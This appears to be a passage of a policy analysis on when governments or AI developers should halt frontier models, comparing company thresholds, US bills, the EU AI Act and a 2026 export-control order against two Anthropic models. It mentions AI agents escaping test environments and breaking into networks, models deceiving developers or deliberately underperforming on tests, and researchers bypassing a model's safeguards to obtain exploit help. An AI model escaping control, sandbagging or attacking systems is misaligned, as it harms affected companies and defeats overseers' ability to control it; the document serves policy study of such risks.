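*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the site AI Lab Watch, had already argued that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. The Astra decision supports this criticism, since outsiders can see that OpenAI took serious precautions but can't check whether it met its own standard.

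### Triggers in public law

Unlike the triggers companies set for themselves, a trigger set by law can require a response that the company cannot waive. Congress set such a trigger for American banks in 1991, after regulators had let failing savings institutions stay open while their losses grew. When a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to put it into receivership or take similar action. The weakness of this measure is that a bank's accounts show trouble late, and the rule did not prevent large losses to the deposit insurance fund after the 2008 financial crisis.

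AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio, so legislators have mostly based triggers on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Training computation becomes a less accurate proxy for danger as developers become more efficient. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after about 27 months a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26, and California's definition would no longer cover the new model. Letting a model reason for longer when it answers can also improve its performance without adding to its training computation.

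Computation is still a sensible way to decide who must run tests, because developers can calculate it in advance, but it is a poor way to decide whose model to block. The European law takes roughly this approach, since a developer may argue that its model is safe despite its size, and the European Commission may designate a smaller model as risky.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed that developers across the industry agree on capability thresholds and that each developer show its safeguards are adequate before crossing one. The first threshold would concern whether developers can still reliably monitor a model, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports.

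OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is a closer measure of capability than computation is. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. Regulators couldn't use the proposal yet, though it is a promising subject for negotiation.

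Any list of triggers will go out of date, so a legislature may let an agency amend it. The European Commission can change the computation threshold without a new law, though the Parliament and the member states' governments can object. American drug law goes further: if a new drug poses "an imminent hazard to the public safety", the attorney general can ban it for two years, with one further year possible, while the government studies it. A similar power over AI would let an agency add a danger that Congress had not foreseen, and the addition would expire unless someone made the case for keeping it.

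Temporary powers tend to last. The US government temporarily banned all chemical relatives of fentanyl in 2018, and Congress kept extending the ban until it made it permanent in 2025.

A review clause only requires someone to reconsider the rule. California's yearly review of its definitions, for example, produces recommendations that the legislature can ignore. A sunset clause ends the rule unless lawmakers renew it, which forces a decision, but not necessarily one based on evidence. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date and later made 14 of them permanent. It let the 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse after ten years, when researchers still could not say whether the ban had reduced deaths. A sunset suits a burdensome restriction such as a halt to training, but it is a poor fit for reporting duties, because their expiry would cut off the information lawmakers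 need for the next decision.

Some triggers are international "red lines", limits that no country is supposed to let anyone cross. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed several, including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. A larger campaign in September 2025 asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

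It is hard to tell when a threshold has been crossed. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, by the company's estimate, but people supervised the work. It is unclear how large that share would have to be, or how light the supervision, before a model was improving itself without human approval. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because they can weigh plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as the amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) would leave the equivalent judgment for loss of control to national AI safety institutes. One reader complained that this postpones the crucial details. It does, but a treaty that specified who decides and what response follows would still settle two questions that governments would otherwise argue about in a crisis.

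### Saturated tests, moving thresholds and self-grading

Tests can become too easy before anyone has agreed on what a perfect score means. Anthropic's quick biology tests became too easy, and Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. Results like these can still trigger a rule that requires safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out danger. Harsher measures need evidence that the danger is real, which these tests can't provide but slower trials could. A law would therefore have to keep the safeguards in place until the results of those trials arrived.

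Companies also revise their thresholds, sometimes as their models approach them.

| Commitment | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical models | Develop further only if the model rates High or lower after safeguards | Develop further if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, persuasion | A tracked danger with its own Critical level | No longer a tracked danger |
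| Anthropic, automated research | Next threshold: a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Next threshold: a model that can compress two years of past AI progress into one |
| Anthropic, missing safeguards | Pause training and release | No pledge to pause |

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework again now that models were reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May.

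*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that someone who wrote a trigger in 2020 might well have called for a pause once AI systems behaved deceptively. AI systems have since done so in experiments, and nobody paused. One can answer that this would have been a bad trigger, since a weak model that deceives people in a contrived test endangers nobody. Karnofsky argues more generally that early commitments are guesses and that people should judge each revision on its merits. That is fair, but a company would make the same argument to escape an inconvenient threshold. A law could make it easier to distinguish justified revisions from self-serving ones by requiring someone other than the developer to approve any loosening.

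Triggers set in advance cover only the dangers that someone listed. Cyber operations had never been a formal category in Anthropic's policy, and version 3.0 removed the references to them. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack. OpenAI had not designated the model behind the Hugging Face attack as Critical, but it paused training for two weeks after the attack. It paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, and TechCrunch linked that pause to a series of security incidents. Anthropic has delayed training new frontier models by six weeks, but it says the delay had nothing to do with incidents.

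Karnofsky replies that many dangers call for the same precautions, such as better protection of model weights, so a trigger for one gives some protection against others. That is true of theft, but protecting weights wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents. A better remedy is to add incidents to the list of triggers. If an agent broke into another company's systems, for example, the developer would have to suspend similar work until an outsider had established the cause. Nobody would have to predict which capability will prove dangerous, but this remedy can work only after a first failure that people survive.

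The most serious of these weaknesses is that developers grade themselves, which makes the other weaknesses harder to correct. A developer chooses the test, reads the result, decides whether the safeguards suffice and can rewrite the rule. Anthropic replies that there are no well-established organisations to review its reports more widely, and Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create them by promising to hire them. Evaluators such as AISI can already check some cyber capabilities. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic is a good reason to start outside checks with the triggers that would stop a release or a training run, since a developer has most reason to misread those.

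## Thresholds written into laws and bills

A law can take the decision to stop a model away from its developer, but its drafters must then specify how severe, likely and imminent the harm must be, which causes count, and who judges whether a model meets the test. American drafters mostly copy one another on severity but disagree about imminence and about who decides.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

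California's SB 53, whose wording later texts borrow, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade their developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

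The definition's flaws do little damage in California, where it determines only what developers must assess and disclose. They matter much more in a federal bill that would let someone stop a model based on the same wording.

Drafters seem to have picked round numbers rather than calculated them. SB 1047 used mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act used 100 people. A House draft in June 2026 adopted California's figures, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A threshold of $1 billion is not very high for a cyberattack. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that the Russian military released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage.

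The phrase "foreseeable and material" sets no minimum probability. A court would probably require more than a trivial chance, but 1% and 20% could both qualify. A fixed minimum for severity can also rank dangers in the wrong order. A 2% chance of a $1.1 billion loss might count as catastrophic, but a 10% chance of a $900 million loss never does, even though its expected cost is higher ($90 million versus $22 million).

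The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up. An agent that stole $200,000 from each of 10,000 companies would take $2 billion, but its developer could argue that these were 10,000 separate incidents. A gradual loss of human influence over governments and companies would fall outside the definition altogether.

### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. Anthropic confirmed this, but the draft is private, so the public knows its terms only from Politico's account and summaries of it.

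Anthropic's proposed bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on California's scale, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. None of the published accounts defines "imminent". A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), paraphrases it as "near-term", which suggests that the harm must be close. If that is right, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might stay on sale until someone seemed likely to try.

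Baker Botts and the news reports list three permitted causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model escaping its developer's control. The draft grew out of Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which included a fourth, automated research that could accelerate or amplify the others. Accounts differ on whether the draft keeps it. Leaving it out would be defensible, since faster research can kill people only through one of the other dangers. Leaving out chemical and nuclear weapons, which count in California, is harder to justify.

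Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine each developer and its models. Business Today reports that developers could pay the evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Because the deadline runs from completion, an evaluator who noticed the danger in the first week of an eight-week review could apparently wait until the end to report it.

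The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic has an interest in that restriction because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

Finally, the draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* contrasts this with Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Amodei had written, more specifically, that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework.

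As reported, the draft probably does not pass this test. One of the enforcement options in the framework would let an agency seek to restrict a developer's models if a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards, even if the harm was not imminent. The agency could also act if the developer had not obtained a proper evaluation. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft represents the framework's proposals, and that may be accurate, because the framework allowed legislators to choose and combine options. But the framework also made overriding state law conditional on a regime that matched its "strongest measures", and a power limited to imminent risks is not the strongest one it described.

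TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked the severity test, remarking that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently would not be a problem. The same objection applies to any numerical threshold. TechSpot also misses that the figures describe possible harm, so a regulator would not have to wait for the harm to occur. Baker Botts correctly notes that no disclosed incident has caused deaths or damage on this scale, but that doesn't show that no model poses such a risk.

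The override of state law is a more serious reason to object. A month before the draft became public, a coalition that included Encode AI, one of SB 53's sponsors, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The AEGIS draft would provide independent evaluation but, as reported, would not let states exceed the federal minimum.

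Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, AFP reports. He also considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, and the text of that bill supports his view.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the House of Representatives with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill uses California's figures and similar causes, but it adds cyber weapons to the list and replaces "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available". This wording is closer to a test of uplift, because it would exclude advanced advice that anyone could find in a textbook but count simple advice available nowhere else.

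The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, only the risk has to be present or impending, and the harm may be years away. Since a catastrophic risk already has to be foreseeable and material, any model that creates one today would qualify. A developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" redundant, and courts usually avoid such readings. Congress should settle the point before it passes the bill, because it determines whether the Secretary could act when the harm is still years away.

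The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of danger. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. It could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 more. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a standard well below proof that something is more likely than not.

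A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed with a new finding. Anyone who violated an order could be fined $10 million a day, and imprisoned for up to ten years if the violation was deliberate.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This would make a cost-benefit calculation a legal test, and private evaluators would have to supply probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can supply for the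 worst outcomes.

If a model failed that test in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the evaluator would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion, rather than wait for the end of the review, as the AEGIS draft apparently allowed. Oddly, the Secretary could then halt the model without weighing its benefits.

### Reviews, duties of care and European powers

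The American AI Security Act would let the government examine a model without first showing any danger. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. The government technology news site MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each covered model before releasing it and again before deploying it with substantial changes. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

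The review would last 30 days and could be extended by 30 more. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, so one it could not meet would effectively block the release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by default. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the reviews instead.

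It makes sense to require no evidence of danger before a review, because the review is how the government gets that evidence. But the review could delay each release by up to two months. The bill is also tied to release, so it would do little about accidents that happen while a developer is still testing a model.

A draft by Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar would have given developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a government power to block certain releases, which companies could challenge in federal court. The senators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary ask for proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic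 Risks* (2026).

The senators never published a text, so its threshold is unknown. Semafor reports that Cruz spoke of catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". A threshold limited to those risks would be narrower than the one in any of the House bills. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Other members of Congress would set the threshold at opposite extremes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which requires harm to have already occurred: the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require no evidence about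 any particular model and would pause advanced development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" rather than a casualty figure. This means a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the European market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. A panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk", a phrase close to Amodei's. The alert prompts the Commission to look into the model but does not require it to act.

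Article 93 contains the Commission's strongest powers. If its evaluation of a model raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission may ask the provider to take measures to reduce that risk. It may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the test for these harsher measures is vaguer: they must be "necessary and appropriate". European courts would still expect the response to be proportionate. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

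The table sets these texts side by side. The entries for the AEGIS and Senate drafts rest on press reports.

| Text | Harm | Must it be imminent? | Causes | Who can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | No | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | Nobody | In force |
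| AEGIS draft | Same as California | Yes; no known definition | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, evading control | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Same as California | Yes; "present or impending" risk | Similar to California, plus cyber weapons | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later | In the House, with 11 co-sponsors |
| American AI Security Act | None required | No | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | The NSA, before release | In House committees |
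| Senate draft | "Catastrophic" risk; no public figure | Unknown | Biological or nuclear threats, according to Cruz | The government; the company could sue | Talks stalled; no public text |
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk"; no figure | No | Any linked to the most capable models | The European Commission | In force |

The American bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but short of the 60 votes most bills need to advance in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override him. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled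 at anything that could hinder the industry, but that Democrats might get help from sceptical Republicans. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Cruz hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk.

The next Senate bill may be quite different from the stalled draft. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took no part in those talks and published her own principles in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards and wants the government and outside groups to test models continuously. She names agents "escaping secure testing environments" as a risk. Her principles don't specify how the government would enforce the standards, so it is unclear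 whether it could stop a model.

### A minor intrusion under each text

Suppose an AI agent built on an unreleased model leaves its test environment and breaks into a real company's network. The agent copies some files, and the developer stops it after two days. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $200,000.

SB 53 would not let California halt anything. Since nobody was hurt, the state would probably not receive an incident report unless the agent had escaped by deceiving its developer. Otherwise, it might learn of the problem from the developer's confidential summaries of the risks of using its models internally, which developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

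The AEGIS draft covers both cyberattacks and models that escape control, so the cause would qualify. Severity is the obstacle, because the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that the intrusion revealed an imminent risk of another 5,000 times as costly. It might succeed if government tests had shown the same model breaking into well-defended networks, but it would almost certainly fail with the intrusion alone. The draft may also, like Anthropic's framework, require developers to report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury, in which case the department might not hear about the intrusion.

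The FRONTIER Act goes much further. It would require the developer to report the loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not it did any harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the House's June draft had already dropped the requirement of actual harm. If the developer was large enough, the department could then order a special assessment. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment that the agent might do far worse next time. A final order would be harder to defend unless the assessment found that a catastrophe was a real possibility.

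The Secretary's order could restrict only particular uses of the model, such as tests that give agents internet access, until the developer had met stated conditions. That would be a proportionate response to this intrusion, whereas suspending the whole model would be excessive.

Under the American AI Security Act, the intrusion would not trigger a halt, because the developer has not yet asked to release the model. The NSA could consider the intrusion in its review and recommend a fix. If the model were already on sale, the bill would apply only when the developer next made a substantial change to the model.

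The Senate draft's duty of care would give the Commerce Secretary a good reason to ask what precautions the developer had taken. It is unclear whether the government could also block the release. If the final bill covered only biological and nuclear threats, as Cruz's description suggests, the government could not block the release over a network intrusion.

The European Commission's powers concern models on the European market, so it probably could not halt the tests. If the developer had already released the model in Europe, the Commission could evaluate it and request better safeguards. It could also ask the developer to withdraw the model, since Article 93 requires no minimum amount of damage, but it would have trouble showing that such a drastic step was necessary after a $200,000 intrusion.

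Lieu's bill would not apply, because the intrusion was not a catastrophe. The Sanders and Casar bill might have barred the developer from building the model. Crowell & Moring also lists two bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and the other from Trahan. These would compensate the company whose network the agent entered and might make developers more careful, but they would not shut down the agent.

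Of these texts, only the FRONTIER Act clearly provides for both a prompt report of such a near miss and a pause in similar tests while an outsider looks for the cause. A $1 billion threshold is reasonable for ordering a model stopped, but too high for requiring a report.

### Judge or agency

The AEGIS draft would require a judge's approval before any halt, while the FRONTIER Act would let an official act first. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary, so requiring their approval need not cause much delay, the usual reason given for letting an official act first. Anthropic's framework suggests fast-tracked lawsuits for imminent risks, or temporary measures that lapse unless a court upholds them. It is not publicly known whether the AEGIS draft includes either.

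Few judges could assess a dispute about whether a model had deliberately underperformed on a test, and a cautious judge might refuse an order simply because the experts disagreed. The Commerce Department has AI specialists and could examine the model. The standard of proof therefore matters a great deal. If the department only had to show a reasonable basis for concern, a judge could check that it was acting in good faith without settling the science. The department would almost never get an order in time if it had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not.

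The argument for having a judge decide is that an official may act from bad motives. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, months before it forced the company to suspend its models. Whether or not those decisions were justified, a company in open conflict with an administration has reason to fear letting a cabinet secretary decide what happens to its products. A judge with life tenure does not depend on the president and has to give reasons.

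The FRONTIER Act has some protections against abuse. The Secretary must put the basis for an order in writing, notify Congress within three days, and lift the order if the risk ends. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days on thin evidence and avoid that review by letting the provisional order lapse.

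Over 45 days, such a halt would cost a company that earned $40 billion a year from the model about $4.9 billion in revenue. The loss to society could be smaller, because many customers would switch to a rival, or larger, if hospitals or banks depended on the model. Either way, the cost of a mistaken halt could exceed $1 billion, the smallest amount of damage that counts as catastrophic. The bill permits a narrower order but does not require one. It ought to require the Secretary to choose the narrowest restriction that would work, because a model that just met the severity threshold might not justify a complete halt even if the harm were certain.

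A better arrangement would combine the two. The department could stop a model immediately, and the order would lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it. In the same example, a mistaken order would cost the company about $770 million before a judge saw the evidence. The government could still respond to an attack in progress, and an official who used an order to punish a company would soon have to explain it in court.

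Both proposals are also meant to block other ways of halting a model. The FRONTIER Act would bar every federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the act's own procedure. Because the bar depends on the reason for the restriction, an official who relied on trade law or government contracts might avoid the procedure. A court could still intervene if it found that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The AEGIS draft reportedly has a wider bar, which would protect developers better but could also stop another agency from acting on a danger the drafters had not named.

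## Government action without a stated threshold

Most of the bills in Congress would specify what an official must show before stopping a model. In June 2026 the US government forced two models offline without any such law. It used export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and never said how much evidence it thought it needed.

### A voluntary framework

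President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. A signing event planned for 21 May did not take place. PBS reports that Trump told journalists at the time that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures how good they are at hacking. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme.

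A model that crosses the classified threshold only becomes eligible for this voluntary process. The order sets no level of danger at which the government may stop a release, and it disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said on social media that overseeing models would be "government overreach".

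However, the disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Trump had therefore declined to create a licensing system for AI but had not stopped officials from using an existing one. The Commerce Department used one ten days later.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

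The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any violation. The requirement would last until the department sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

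The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a "misunderstanding". Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It thought the vulnerabilities were minor and said other public models could find them too. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

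Officials blamed Anthropic for the severity of the order. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Another told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to ..." (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, 2026).

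Anthropic's staff and officials then met almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The list of partners included more than 100 American institutions, some of them government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The State of AI reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list and to require licences again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

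According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), to redeploy the model the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings of serious bypasses, and computing power for testing and research.

### Whether the evidence supported the order

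Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing centre.

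Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and consider both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts give the order little support, though they may have reached that view only after Lutnick sent the letter.

Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, but it gave more detail than the government did. It repeated the work in the Amazon report with weaker models. Three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. If other models offered the same help, withdrawing Fable 5 removed almost none of the risk the report revealed. By the threshold formula, even a high probability of harm would then not justify withdrawing it.

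These tests show that the Amazon researchers had obtained nothing special from Fable 5, but they can't rule out a worse bypass that a foreign intelligence agency might have found with more time. Anthropic itself thought that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The government could reasonably have worried about that, but it would then have been acting on a forecast and should have said so.

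No official publicly described an attack in preparation. The official who spoke to Axios said that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. This is a fairly good argument for acting while harm can still be prevented. Mythos models had already done well in British government hacking tests, and if a foreign agency used one to find a flaw in an American network, it would still know about the flaw after the model was switched off. But the same argument applied on 9 June, when the government had apparently approved Fable 5's release. Lutnick also did not rely on it when he withdrew the controls. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

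The government described more than one specific threat. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The press heard mostly about the bypass. Semafor also reported a concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

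Each of these would call for a different remedy. A better classifier would address the bypass, and stricter vetting of customers would address the fear about partners. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards. Fear of Chinese spies does not explain why a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices needed a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the military-intelligence concern in the models' reported abilities, but no precedent for using it against every foreign person regardless of country.

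The measure was therefore far broader than the disclosed threat. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5 because of one narrow bypass. It also says the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. The department could have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique or barred particular customers, and it did write a narrower order two weeks later. If officials did ask for a voluntary pause first, they tried a gentler method, but a pause would have cut off just as many people.

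The government corrected the order in eighteen days, less than half the time a provisional order could last under the FRONTIER Act. But Anthropic had no hearing and no published criteria to meet, so it had to satisfy the same official who had issued the order. A company in that position has good reason to accept conditions whether or not they address the danger.

### Doubts about the legal power

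A customer of Anthropic's with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. According to Mayer Brown, that argument had a chance because the department's export bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely on someone else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Most people use Claude this way. A bill in Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked this power. The courts may never settle the question, because Lutnick withdrew the controls before any reported ruling.

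Some harm from the order will outlast it. William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce who once ran the export-control system, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls lead foreign buyers to look for other suppliers, as happened with satellites and encryption, while overly loose ones let adversaries obtain the technology. He sees no good balance between the two, and he doubts that technical fixes such as a better classifier can be permanent. His doubts weaken both Anthropic's assurances and the government's reason for lifting the controls.

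### The case for secrecy and speed

Publishing a working bypass or explaining which government systems were not yet ready to withstand attackers would help those attackers. Speed also matters when a model is already in public use. The department can send a letter like Lutnick's without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Kessler confirmed that no such review took place. He also told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

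These are good reasons to keep the technique from the public, but not from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem, or from Congress, which can hear evidence in private. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), asking for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind his decision and offering a classified meeting if necessary. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would end the restriction. Lutnick could have answered all of these questions without describing the bypass. One of the four members, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

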